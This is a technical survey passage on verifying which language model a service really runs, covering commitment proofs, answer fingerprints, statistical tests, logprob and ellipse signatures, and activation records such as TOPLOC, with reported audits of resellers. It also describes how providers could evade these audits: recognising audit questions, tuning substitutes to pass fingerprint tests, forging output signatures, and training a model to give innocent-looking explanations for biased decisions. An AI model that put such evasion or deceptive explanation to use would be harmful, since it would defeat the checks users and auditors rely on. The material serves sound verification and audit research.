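where q is the probability that the provider cannot tell a check question from the rest. With 400 questions, 20 perfectly disguised checks and 2 changed answers, the chance is about 10%. If the provider has to change 80 answers, it is about 99%. For an identity audit, m/n would be the share of questions on which the audit interface and the public service disagree. Checks taken from the public service can therefore reveal a substitute there even if every answer in the audit came from the claimed model.

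### Proofs that bind an explanation to a model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to tie an explanation to a model that stays secret. The provider, such as a bank, first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each decision, the provider then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a calculation correctly with the committed weights and reveals nothing else about them.

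To prove a LIME explanation, the method has the customer send her application with a random number, to which the bank adds a secret number it committed to earlier. The sum determines the altered copies of the application that LIME uses, so neither side can choose them to suit itself. The bank runs the committed model on the copies and fits the linear explanation to the outputs. The proof covers the copies, the outputs and the fit. To save time, it only verifies that the fit is close enough to the best possible one, rather than repeating the search for it.

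The neural networks tested had two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights. On a server with 64 processors, generating a proof for one of them took up to about 1.5 minutes. Checking the proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. Generating a proof for a more elaborate version of LIME, which first finds the nearest input with a different decision, took almost 5 minutes. The researchers also tested forests of five or six decision trees, but no model close to the size of a modern chatbot.

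A valid proof establishes the second and third premises, because it shows that the explanation and the decision both come from the committed model. It does not show that the committed model is the one the auditor examined. To confirm that, she would need to see the weights and check that they produce the published commitment. The proof software works with whole numbers, so the researchers rounded the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%. If the auditor tested the original weights, the proofs apply to a slightly different model.

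The proof also cannot rule out that the bank trained the deployed model to give innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. Such an explanation would mislead people about the bank's reasons, but it would still come from the model that made the decision.

Who receives the proofs determines whether the bank has to use the committed model for ordinary customers. If every customer gets a proof and checks it against the same public commitment, the bank cannot use a substitute for any of their decisions. If only the auditor gets proofs, the bank can run the committed model for her and a different one for everyone else.

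## Fingerprints read from a model's answers

Few services supply proofs of that kind, but an auditor can search any service's answers for patterns that distinguish the claimed model from others. She doesn't need the provider's help, but she first needs answers from a reference copy of the model. If the model is closed, she usually has to buy them from the developer's own service.

### Asking a model its name

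The simplest test is to ask "Who are you?" A language model cannot inspect its own weights, so it can give its name only if it learned the name in training or the system prompt states it. Cai and colleagues put such questions 500 times each to four open-weight models and their 8-bit versions. The replies gave at most a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When they asked directly about size or quantization, the models often refused to answer or made up a figure, and fewer than 5% of the replies were right. A correct name therefore cannot distinguish a large model from a smaller one in the same family or from its own quantized version.

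One line in a system prompt can change how a model answers when asked what it is. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often, although some occasionally contradicted the instruction. A wrong name is also ambiguous, because an honest provider may have given its assistant a brand name, or a model trained on text written by another model may have picked up that model's name. Asking a model what it is works best for detecting careless substitution, as with the host whose supposed Llama 4 Maverick called itself Gemma.

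### Classifiers and chosen questions

LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) sends a model eight questions, chosen because different models answer them differently. A trained network turns the eight answers into a list of numbers. The software stores a similar list, or template, for each known model, and names the model whose template is closest to the new list. An auditor can add a new model by recording its answers.

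In *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of resellers, Zhang and colleagues measured LLMmap's error rates on six services they set up themselves. Three ran the model they claimed to run and three ran a substitute. LLMmap wrongly rejected the claimed model in 3% of trials and missed the substitute in 5%. At those rates, the likelihood ratio of a rejection, for the claimed model against a substitute, is 0.03/0.95, or about 0.03, which is strong evidence against the provider. However, the substitutes were a much smaller model from another developer, a different version, and a version without step-by-step reasoning, so the test did not cover quantized copies.

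Classifiers can also learn to identify models from their answers to ordinary questions, but they become less accurate as the models become more alike. Cai and colleagues found that the type of classifier that told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time was right about 80% of the time for larger and smaller models of the same series, and only about 50% of the time for models and their 8-bit copies. None of the four classifiers they tried on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters did better than guessing at telling a model from its 8-bit copy.

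### Comparing whole distributions

A classifier looks for features that separate the models it was trained on. Gao and colleagues' equality test instead compares all the answers from the service with all the answers from the reference copy, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent answers from the reference copy P, y and y′ are independent answers from the service Q, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are, here by counting the positions where their tokens match. If the service runs the claimed model, its answers are on average as similar to reference answers as reference answers are to each other, and the three terms cancel.

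For example, suppose the claimed model answers a one-word question with "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20% of the time, while the substitute gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the claimed model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the substitute, and also 0.5 for one answer from each model. The squared distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

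Mixed routing, in which the provider sends only a share ε of requests to the substitute, multiplies the difference between the two distributions by ε and the squared distance by ε². If a fifth of the requests are substituted, the squared distance falls from 0.18 to 0.0072, which random variation between samples can easily hide.

The test lost power in the same way in Cai and colleagues' experiment. With two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and 25 prompts from Wikipedia, it did no better than chance when an 8-bit copy generated 20% of the answers. With smaller models, it detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time even when the copy generated every answer.

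Simpler comparisons also failed. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were too close to distinguish the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 (78.17%) from its 8-bit copy (77.84%). Word-for-word matching was too strict, because across 100 prompts at temperature 0, the answers from various commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

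An auditor can reduce this variation by asking for single facts. If a fact is well known, nearly every model gives the same answer, and if it is too obscure, even the claimed model changes its answer from one request to the next. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts between these extremes, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a laboratory chemical. A model may reliably give the same answer to such a question while other models answer differently. The test checks only whether the service's answer agrees with the reference copy's, so the answer can be wrong, and a wrong answer that a model always repeats can be especially distinctive.

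The method, knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, has three stages:

1. The auditor asks the reference copy to propose little-known numerical facts in 15 fields, such as chemistry and astronomy. She keeps the questions that it answers consistently under different settings and, in most cases, drops those that a cheap model answers in the same way.
2. She asks the reference copy the remaining questions again and counts how often it disagrees with its recorded answers. From this count she calculates p₀, an upper limit on its true rate of disagreement, with 99% confidence.
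3. She puts the questions to the service. If k of the n usable answers disagree with the record, she calculates the probability of seeing at least that many disagreements at the rate p₀:

p = Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

The auditor rejects the claim if p is below 0.05. With 300 answers and an upper limit of 4%, she would expect at most about 12 disagreements from the claimed model. The probability of 18 or more is 5.9% and of 19 or more is 3.4%, so she would reject the claim at 19 or more disagreements. The calculation assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which may not hold because she sends the questions in groups of ten.

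In a test of four models, the reference copy repeated its recorded answers to these questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. Fang and colleagues then tested 16 commercial models against one another. The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models, or in 28 more tests with new questions in September 2026. If those 44 tests were independent, the results are consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 6.6%.

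Swaps to a more expensive model were harder to detect, because a stronger model gets many of the same facts right. The method missed 13 of 85 such cases, but providers have little reason to make that change. It also flagged none of nine services running 8-bit or 4-bit versions of the claimed model. Fang and colleagues count this as robustness, but an auditor whose findings apply only to the original weights learns almost nothing from a pass about whether the model was quantized.

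They also compared the method with earlier ones on five models under six configurations, which varied the system prompt, the temperature and whether the service added retrieved documents. ZeroPrint is Shao and colleagues' gradient estimate, and IRIS is Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a failed test, which is the false alarm rate divided by the detection rate.

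| Method | False alarms | Substitutions detected | Likelihood ratio for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 | too few false alarms to estimate |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 | 0.25 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 | 0.83 |
| Equality test | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 | 0.97 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 | 1.02 |

A failed LLMmap test was strong evidence against the provider in Zhang and colleagues' trial but almost worthless as evidence in Fang and colleagues' trial. The equality test did badly because it reacts to any change in the answers, and Fang and colleagues had recorded its reference under one configuration. They also had to adapt some of the rival methods, whose designers might have chosen different thresholds.

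Changing the name in the system prompt didn't affect KBF. When the researchers told 15 other models that they were Claude Opus 4.6, each still matched its own recorded answers. But these records can become outdated. Six months after making the first ones, the researchers retested 11 models. Ten still matched, but GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its record had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor who hadn't rechecked that record would have blamed an honest reseller for the change.

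### Separating changed settings from a changed model

Providers often choose the temperature and other sampling settings without telling users. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, separates the effects of these choices from those of substituting another model. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat less predictable, whereas a provider that uses another model for a tenth of its answers adds a few that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write.

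The auditor runs the claimed model herself and calculates how surprising it finds each token of an answer. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. For an answer of L tokens, the score at temperature T is

z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal the model expects at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. If the model expects a total surprisal of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a total of 58 scores 3.6.

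The auditor then looks for the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of any shift common to all the answers. She counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts from genuine configurations. For short answers from one Qwen model, the threshold for the count was 7 out of 200. Without the temperature adjustment, the threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature, and the test lost all its power in three of four settings.

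With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the claimed Qwen model. When it came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers.

The test also failed to distinguish an added system prompt from a substituted model. A provider that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so she can use the method on open-weight models, but on closed models only if the developer gives her access.

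### Authorized variants

Some legitimate changes alter a model's answers more than substituting another model does. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, studied this problem in coding agents, which read, edit and run code for a user. Providers may switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, add instructions, or use an official 8-bit version of the model. In tests of services that claimed to run Qwen3.5-27B, the equality test and IRIS rejected every honest provider that had switched reasoning off. KBF rejected honest providers in 67.5% of audits when those providers used the model's official reasoning settings. KBF's record of no false alarms therefore applies only to the kinds of change that Fang and colleagues tested.

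Collecting more data makes this problem worse. With enough answers, a test against a single reference configuration will detect any real difference from it, including a permitted one. When Lu and colleagues tested their own evidence this way on open-weight models, quadrupling the number of coding tasks raised the false alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

*CertClaim*, published in November 2026, makes the permitted configurations part of the identity claim. The provider claims to be running a particular model in one of the configurations on an agreed list. For each configuration g, the auditor records the claimed model at work on coding tasks. She then calculates a p-value, p(g), from all her evidence together: how the agent works, how much text it produces, and how it answers separate questions such as KBF's. She rejects the claim only if every configuration fits badly:

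max p(g) ≤ 0.05, taken over all permitted configurations g

The order of these steps matters because a substitute may match different configurations on different kinds of evidence. Suppose the list has two configurations, with reasoning on and off. A substitute's way of working fits the first (p = 0.40) but not the second (p = 0.001), while its answers to factual questions fit the second (p = 0.30) but not the first (p = 0.001). If the auditor judged each kind of evidence separately, each would fit a permitted configuration and the substitute would pass. *CertClaim* first combines the evidence within each configuration, which gives both configurations a p-value of 0.002 after a correction for using two tests, so the auditor rejects the claim.

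Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models in 18 settings, and the false alarm rate was not demonstrably above 5% in any setting. With their method, a randomly chosen substitute looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service 99.2% of the time on average, compared with at most 77% for the earlier methods. The 99.2% figure fell to 87.7% for substitutes made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model.

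The result still depends on which configurations are listed. An honest provider using an unlisted configuration may fail, and each added configuration gives a substitute model another chance to pass. Audit findings can also limit which configurations belong on the list. For example, if the auditor measured refusals of dangerous requests under one system prompt, a configuration with a different prompt should be listed only if she has tested it too.

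### Token counts

Xi used the token counts that services report to test possible identities for Ox Alpha. In August 2026, Chen tested whether such counts could show that two models belong to the same family (*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, 2026). Chen sent 30 texts to each of two models and, for each text, subtracted one model's count from the other's. The score was the share of texts with the most common difference. For example, if the difference was 12 tokens for 27 of the 30 texts, the score would be 0.9.

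On the 12 pairs of models used to develop the test, a threshold of 0.725 separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. Chen then ran a holdout test, applying the same threshold to 12 new pairs. Only six gave enough usable data, because some services omitted the counts, limited the number of requests or refused access. The test correctly rejected both unrelated pairs but recognised only two of the four related ones. A pair of Qwen 3.8 models scored 0.54, and a pair of DeepSeek V4 models scored 0.43.

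Six pairs are too few to estimate error rates precisely, but the two failures show that models sold under the same family name can produce different token counts. Matching counts are good evidence that two services split and wrap text in the same way, but weak evidence that their models share weights, because unrelated models can share a tokenizer and a reseller can rewrite the reported counts.

### Audits of resellers

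Unofficial resellers often sell access to models for less than the developers charge, or in countries where the developers do not offer it. Zhang and colleagues call these services shadow APIs and found 17 of them in the code or methods of 187 research papers. They audited three services between September and December 2025, testing eight claimed models on each. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83%) failed LLMmap's fingerprint check because the nearest match was a different model. Another three matched the right model, but at a distance more than 25% greater than the official service's.

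| Claimed model | Reseller | Nearest match | Distance to nearest match | Official service's distance to its own template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | 19.0 | 17.0 |

LLMmap's identification of the two GPT-5 services as GLM-4-9B is doubtful. GLM-4-9B is a small model, yet these services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Their answers were also far from the GLM-4-9B template. LLMmap could return this match if the services ran a model or configuration missing from its library. The identification of the GPT-4o-mini service as Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, because its answers were closer to the Qwen2.5-7B template than the official service's answers were to their own, and its mathematics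 score was much lower than the official service's.

In four of the 11 failures, the nearest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a reseller trying to save money would usually have little reason to serve. The number of failures is also hard to interpret without a reliable false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 3%, at which fewer than one of 24 honest services would fail on average. But when Fang and colleagues tested LLMmap on 16 genuine models using LLMmap's preferred setup, 5 failed. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce 11 or more failures about 10% of the time. All eight official services passed in Zhang and colleagues' audit, which favours the lower rate, but eight are too few to rule out the higher one.

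Fang and colleagues audited resellers and flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms. A 5% false alarm rate would produce one or two flags if every service were genuine. On one platform, answers from the service sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the record on 47.9% of questions, compared with 4.3% for the genuine model. Answers from two other flagged services differed on only 8.2% and 9.0% of questions, close to the threshold.

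Six of the seven flagged services claimed to run Claude models, which were the most expensive in the audit. The researchers also compared the cheap and expensive tiers that seven platforms offered for the same model. They flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on five of the cheap tiers but only one of the expensive ones. Both patterns are consistent with resellers substituting cheaper models to save money, although a cheap tier could also use the real model with settings that cost less to run.

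### What else can explain a failure

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. With 250 requests per audit, the method had a high detection rate across 240 pairs of claimed and substitute models. But even small configuration changes made some unchanged models fail the audit, and the answers could not show whether the provider had changed the model, added retrieved documents or altered another part of the service.

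Some failures in Zhang and colleagues' audit have an explanation of this kind. Two resellers' DeepSeek-Reasoner services matched DeepSeek-Chat. Of the two models, only DeepSeek-Reasoner uses step-by-step reasoning, so a reseller could have produced this result by switching reasoning off.

A service can also pass the fingerprint check while behaving very differently from the model the auditor tested. The three resellers whose Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse than Google's on medical exam questions all matched that model. Zhang and colleagues suggest the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning disabled or sharply limited. If so, LLMmap identified the weights correctly but did not detect a change that would invalidate many audit findings.

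To narrow down the cause of a failure, the auditor can retest the reference copy on the same day, in case the developer has updated it. She can also repeat the audit with reasoning on and off and at several temperatures. If one of these configurations reproduces the service's answers, a changed setting becomes a more likely explanation than a substituted model. If none does, the provider may still be using a configuration she has not tried.

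### Image generators

Similar tests exist for models that produce images. In *AuthPrint* (2025), a trusted verifier trains a detector to recognise hidden patterns in a certified image generator's output before the generator is deployed. The verifier can later check whether new images fit those patterns, without special hardware or any change to the generator. As with text, the verifier first needs access to the genuine model, and a match shows only that the checked images are consistent with that model.

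### Recognised questions and adapted substitutes

All these tests assume that the service treats the auditor's questions like anyone else's. A provider that recognises the auditor's questions can send only those to the claimed model, so the earlier sampling calculation for mixed routing no longer applies. LLMmap is vulnerable because its eight questions are fixed and public. KBF can generate new questions for each audit. It still detected all ten substitutions in each of four trials that changed the form of the questions, including one that sent them one at a time in ordinary language. But Fang and colleagues do not claim security against a provider that recognises every question. *API-TAIL* uses prompts from real conversations, along with code and mathematics, and Lu and colleagues use coding tasks. Both sets of prompts are harder to tell apart from normal use.

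The detection rates also may not hold if a provider adapts the substitute to the test. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026), Zhang, Li and Wang got cheaper models past representative fingerprint tests. The 155 substitutes that KBF detected were ordinary commercial models. Detecting them is good evidence that KBF catches careless substitution, but it does not show how often a provider that prepared for the test would pass.

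## Signatures in output probabilities

Tests on text measure what a model tends to write, and a substitute may share or learn those tendencies. Logprobs allow a stricter test because a model's last layers can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible sets of token scores, and their weights determine which ones. If a service returns scores that the claimed model cannot produce, something else produced or altered them.

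### The linear signature

Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it reduces the text so far to a final hidden state h, a list of d numbers. It then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary, to get the logits:

ℓ = Wh

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, d is 8,192 and v is 128,256. A suitable set of 8,192 logits therefore determines the other 120,064.

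In a toy model with three tokens and d = 1, the matrix W might be the single column (3, 1, −4). Every logit vector is then a multiple of that column, so the logits can be (6, 2, −8) or (−3, −1, 4), but never (1, 0, −1). Similarly, the outputs of a real model fill only a d-dimensional slice of the v-dimensional space of possible outputs.

Services that expose probabilities usually return logprobs, which differ from the logits by a constant at each step. Centring subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary from each value, which removes the constant, so centred logprobs equal centred logits. After collecting d independent outputs from the claimed model, an auditor can test whether a new output is a weighted sum of them. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) applies this test to Pythia 70M, a small open model with many published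 checkpoints (copies saved during training). An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted that checkpoint but not the neighbouring checkpoints or any of the other models tested.

Anyone else who can get logprobs from the service can also learn the slice by collecting d outputs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's permission in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For under $20, they recovered the final matrix of two older models, ada and babbage, up to a linear transformation. They estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix would cost under $2,000. A provider that knows the slice can adjust a substitute's logprobs to fit it, so a match with the linear signature is good evidence against careless substitution but not against spoofing.

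### From a sphere to an ellipse

Nearly all current language models also normalise the hidden state just before the final matrix, which constrains the outputs further. One common method divides a list of numbers x by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(ε + mean(x²))

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε and a fixed scale factor, the result x̂ always has length 1, so it lies on a sphere. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number in γ, adds a learned number in β, and applies W. With C standing for centring and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the centred logits are

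Cℓ = CW(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

These steps stretch, rotate and shift the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, propose using this ellipse to identify the model. To check an output, the auditor reverses the steps:

x̂ = ((CW)⁺Cℓ − β) / γ

Here (CW)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes CW. If the output came from the claimed model, the length of x̂ is very close to 1. The auditor needs W, γ and β, but not the prompt or the model's other layers, and she can check each generated token separately.

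In two dimensions, suppose model A sends the point (cos t, sin t) on the unit circle to (2cos t, sin t), while model B sends it to (cos t, 2sin t). Their outputs (x, y) satisfy different equations:

A: (x/2)² + y² = 1

B: x² + (y/2)² = 1

The output (1.2, 0.8) gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 in A's equation and 1.44 + 0.16 = 1.6 in B's, so it fits A but not B. The linear signature cannot distinguish these models, because each can produce outputs in every direction in the plane.

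The two ellipses cross at four points, where an output fits both models. If A's outputs are spread evenly over t and the auditor accepts any length between 0.99 and 1.01, about 0.85% of A's outputs would pass the check for B. If B's outputs always pass, a single pass favours B over A with a likelihood ratio of about 120.

### The test on open models

Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipse on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. Because the models have different vocabularies, the researchers found the tokens the models share and fitted each model's outputs to every other model's linear slice. This gave the outputs the linear signature of the model they were compared with, so only the ellipse could distinguish the two models.

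In every comparison, the outputs were closest on average to the ellipse of the model that had generated them, by several orders of magnitude. The comparisons included the second-to-last checkpoint of Olmo 2, which the ellipse still clearly separated from the final version. The study reports average distances but does not set a threshold or measure error rates, so it does not give a likelihood ratio for a live audit.

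A service's settings can also move its outputs off the ellipse. A temperature of 2, for example, halves the logits, so model A's output becomes (0.6, 0.4) and its equation gives 0.25. Every other output from A would also give 0.25, so the auditor can recognise a constant temperature and correct for it.

### Models that share a final layer

The ellipse depends only on W, γ and β. A provider could therefore fine-tune just the earlier layers, or change the system prompt, without changing the ellipse. When the logits change but the linear signature does not, Finlayson and colleagues (2024) interpret this as a sign of one of these two changes. If the linear signature also changes, they infer that the provider has fine-tuned the whole model.

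According to the 2025 paper, quantization should not affect the ellipse, because providers generally leave the final matrix at its original precision. The claimed model and its 8-bit version would then be about equally likely to pass the test, giving a likelihood ratio of about 1. Comparing all the weight matrices could reveal quantization, but requires access to the weights.

### The cost of recovering an ellipse

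To forge the ellipse signature with known methods, someone without the weights first has to recover the ellipse from the model's outputs. The general equation is

Σ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ Pᵢxᵢ = 1

where the first sum runs over all pairs with i ≤ j. It has d(d + 1)/2 unknown values of Q and d of P, a total of d(d + 3)/2. That is five unknowns for the ellipses of models A and B, and 8,394,752 for a model with d = 4,096. The linear signature of the same model requires only 4,096 outputs.

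Services return only a few logprobs per request, so collecting each output can take many requests. The total cost grows slightly faster than d³. Finlayson and colleagues estimated this cost from OpenAI's prices in September 2025.

| Model | d | Outputs needed | Estimated query cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
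| Hypothetical 70B model at gpt-4-turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16,487,421 |

These figures depend on API prices, which can fall quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The same cut would reduce the last figure in the table to about $3.3 million.

The computing time is a harder obstacle. Fitting the ellipse means solving about d² equations in d² unknowns, which takes time proportional to d⁶ with standard methods. The researchers recovered the ellipse accurately for a model with a million parameters and d = 64, and timed the calculation for up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. A model with d = 8,192 has 32 times as many dimensions as the largest case they timed, so it would take about a billion times as long. They extrapolate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, but warn that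 this is only a rough guide.

The evidence that these signatures resist forgery is that known methods of forging them are too slow, which is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee. In the worst case, a forger needs on the order of d² outputs to be certain of even one new point on the ellipse. But nobody has proved that forging a signature from those outputs must take d⁶ steps, and a faster method may exist. Even with current methods, the running time grows only as a power of d, whereas designers of cryptographic systems aim for attack times that grow exponentially with key length.

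### Token rankings

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, uses only the order of the tokens by probability. The toy model with W = (3, 1, −4) can produce only two of the six orders of its tokens, 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1. For a real model, software can check whether any hidden state would produce a given ranking.

The signature is very sensitive to changes in the final matrix. After one training step that changed no weight by more than 0.000122, a small Pythia model could not produce any of the 100 full rankings recorded before the step. Much shorter lists can also reveal a change. In one trial with Olmo 3 8B, the 2,481 most likely tokens, in order, ruled out the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Finding that number took about half an hour.

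The paper proves that constructing a final matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known fast solution. This result is stronger than the one for the ellipse, but it applies to the hardest cases, and nobody knows how hard typical cases are. It also concerns forging a whole final matrix. For both signatures, it is still unknown whether individual outputs would be easier to forge.

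### A third party that holds the key

The 2025 paper compares the ellipse to the secret key in a message authentication code, a system in which two parties share a key that lets one verify messages from the other. Its proposed protocol has three steps:

1. The provider gives a trusted third party the ellipse, but not the rest of the model.
2. The service returns logprobs with its answers, and users keep them.
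3. If someone disputes where an answer came from, the third party checks whether its logprobs lie on the ellipse.

For example, if a user sued over a harmful answer that the provider denied generating, the third party could give evidence about which of them is right without publishing the model or the provider's hidden prompt.

In an identity audit, the third party would have to compute the ellipse from the weights the auditor examined. Otherwise, the provider could register a substitute model's ellipse from the start.

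Anyone who can verify outputs with the key can also forge them. The protocol can expose a reseller who offers a cheaper model under a closed model's name, because the reseller doesn't know that closed model's ellipse. It protects much less against the developer, who knows the ellipse and could adjust a substitute's logprobs to fit it. If a model's weights are public, anyone can do the same, so a match can help rule out careless substitution but not spoofing.

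Someone could also misuse genuine logprobs by saving sets from many answers and arranging them to accompany a text the model never wrote, because each set stays on the ellipse wherever it appears. Finlayson and colleagues suggest two defences. The provider could give the third party a database of every output, although this might be too expensive for a large service. Or the third party could use a model trained to reconstruct earlier text from logprobs. If the first half of an answer differs from what this model reconstructs from the second half's logprobs, someone has probably tampered with the sequence.

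An auditor with the complete model has another option, which is to replay the provider's computation on the same text.

### Access to logprobs

The ellipse check needs logprobs for at least d tokens at each step. Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 services in March 2025 and found that none returned more than 20, so they considered even the linear check impractical. An auditor could get the missing values by repeating requests with the setting that favours chosen tokens, but several large providers have removed or restricted that setting. The information an auditor needs for a signature also reveals part of the model, so providers have a security reason to withhold it.

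When an auditor has only a few logprobs, a mismatch can still be informative, but a match is weak evidence. Suppose the auditor sees only the first coordinate of an output in the two-dimensional example. Model B's first coordinate is always between −1 and 1, so a value of 1.2 rules it out, but a value of 0.5 could come from either model.

Access to logprobs has since become more limited for some leading models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. GPT-6.1 Terra supports it but defaults to "medium", so an auditor who turned reasoning off to get logprobs would be testing a different configuration from the one many users get.

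Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). LangChain, which publishes software for building AI applications, documents a limit of 20 candidate tokens per step. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that those two models returned no logprobs, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Anthropic's documentation from the time of Claude Opus 4 listed logprobs among the settings that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignored.

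Rankings would reveal less than logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a provider could return the d most likely tokens in order, without their probabilities. In their experiments, lists of that length distinguished all models except nearly identical ones but did not reveal the final matrix accurately. For Olmo 3 8B, the provider would have to return 4,096 ranked tokens at each step.

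## Fingerprints taken from internal activations

A language model produces logprobs at the end of its computation. The layers before that produce thousands of activations for every token, and an auditor who can compare these activations with those of a reference copy needs much less text to notice a change in the model than one who has only logprobs.

The provider answers a request as usual and saves a compressed record of the activations along with the answer. A verifier (the auditor, or anyone else with a reference copy of the model) then feeds the prompt and answer into that copy, computes the corresponding activations and checks them against the record. The copy does not generate its own answer, so a chance difference in one word cannot make the two texts diverge.

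Replay is also faster than the original run, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues say this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second. Like *API-TAIL*'s test, replay requires the claimed model's weights. The verifier also needs the whole input, including any hidden system prompt.

### The largest activations: TOPLOC

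Saving the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens, at 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes by recording only the 128 largest values, once every 32 tokens.

Large activation values are the most reproducible. A value near zero is often what remains after two large numbers cancel, so it can consist mostly of rounding error. Computers store each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. At the 2,048th token of answers to 2,000 prompts, the exponents matched exactly 99.5% of the time for the 128 largest values and 91.5% of the time for all 4,096.

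Storing 128 positions and values directly would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead stores the coefficients of a polynomial that gives the right value at each position. Suppose there were only two large values, 5 at position 2 and 7 at position 3. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so TOPLOC would store only the numbers 2 and 1. The verifier learns from her own run that the largest values are at positions 2 and 3, puts those positions into the formula, and gets 5 and 7 back. The real method uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, which avoids rounding errors in the polynomial itself.

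For models that run at 16-bit precision, the verifier rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. She also rejects it if, among the values whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8.

| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The claimed model on other processors or with other attention software | at most 28 |
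| The claimed model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| The claimed model with a hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| The claimed model with a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing how far honest runs differed, which is partly why those runs raised no false alarms. But the gap between 28 and 67 is wide, and it shows that the test can detect a changed system prompt as well as a changed model. Smaller changes are harder to detect. The researchers found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be difficult too.

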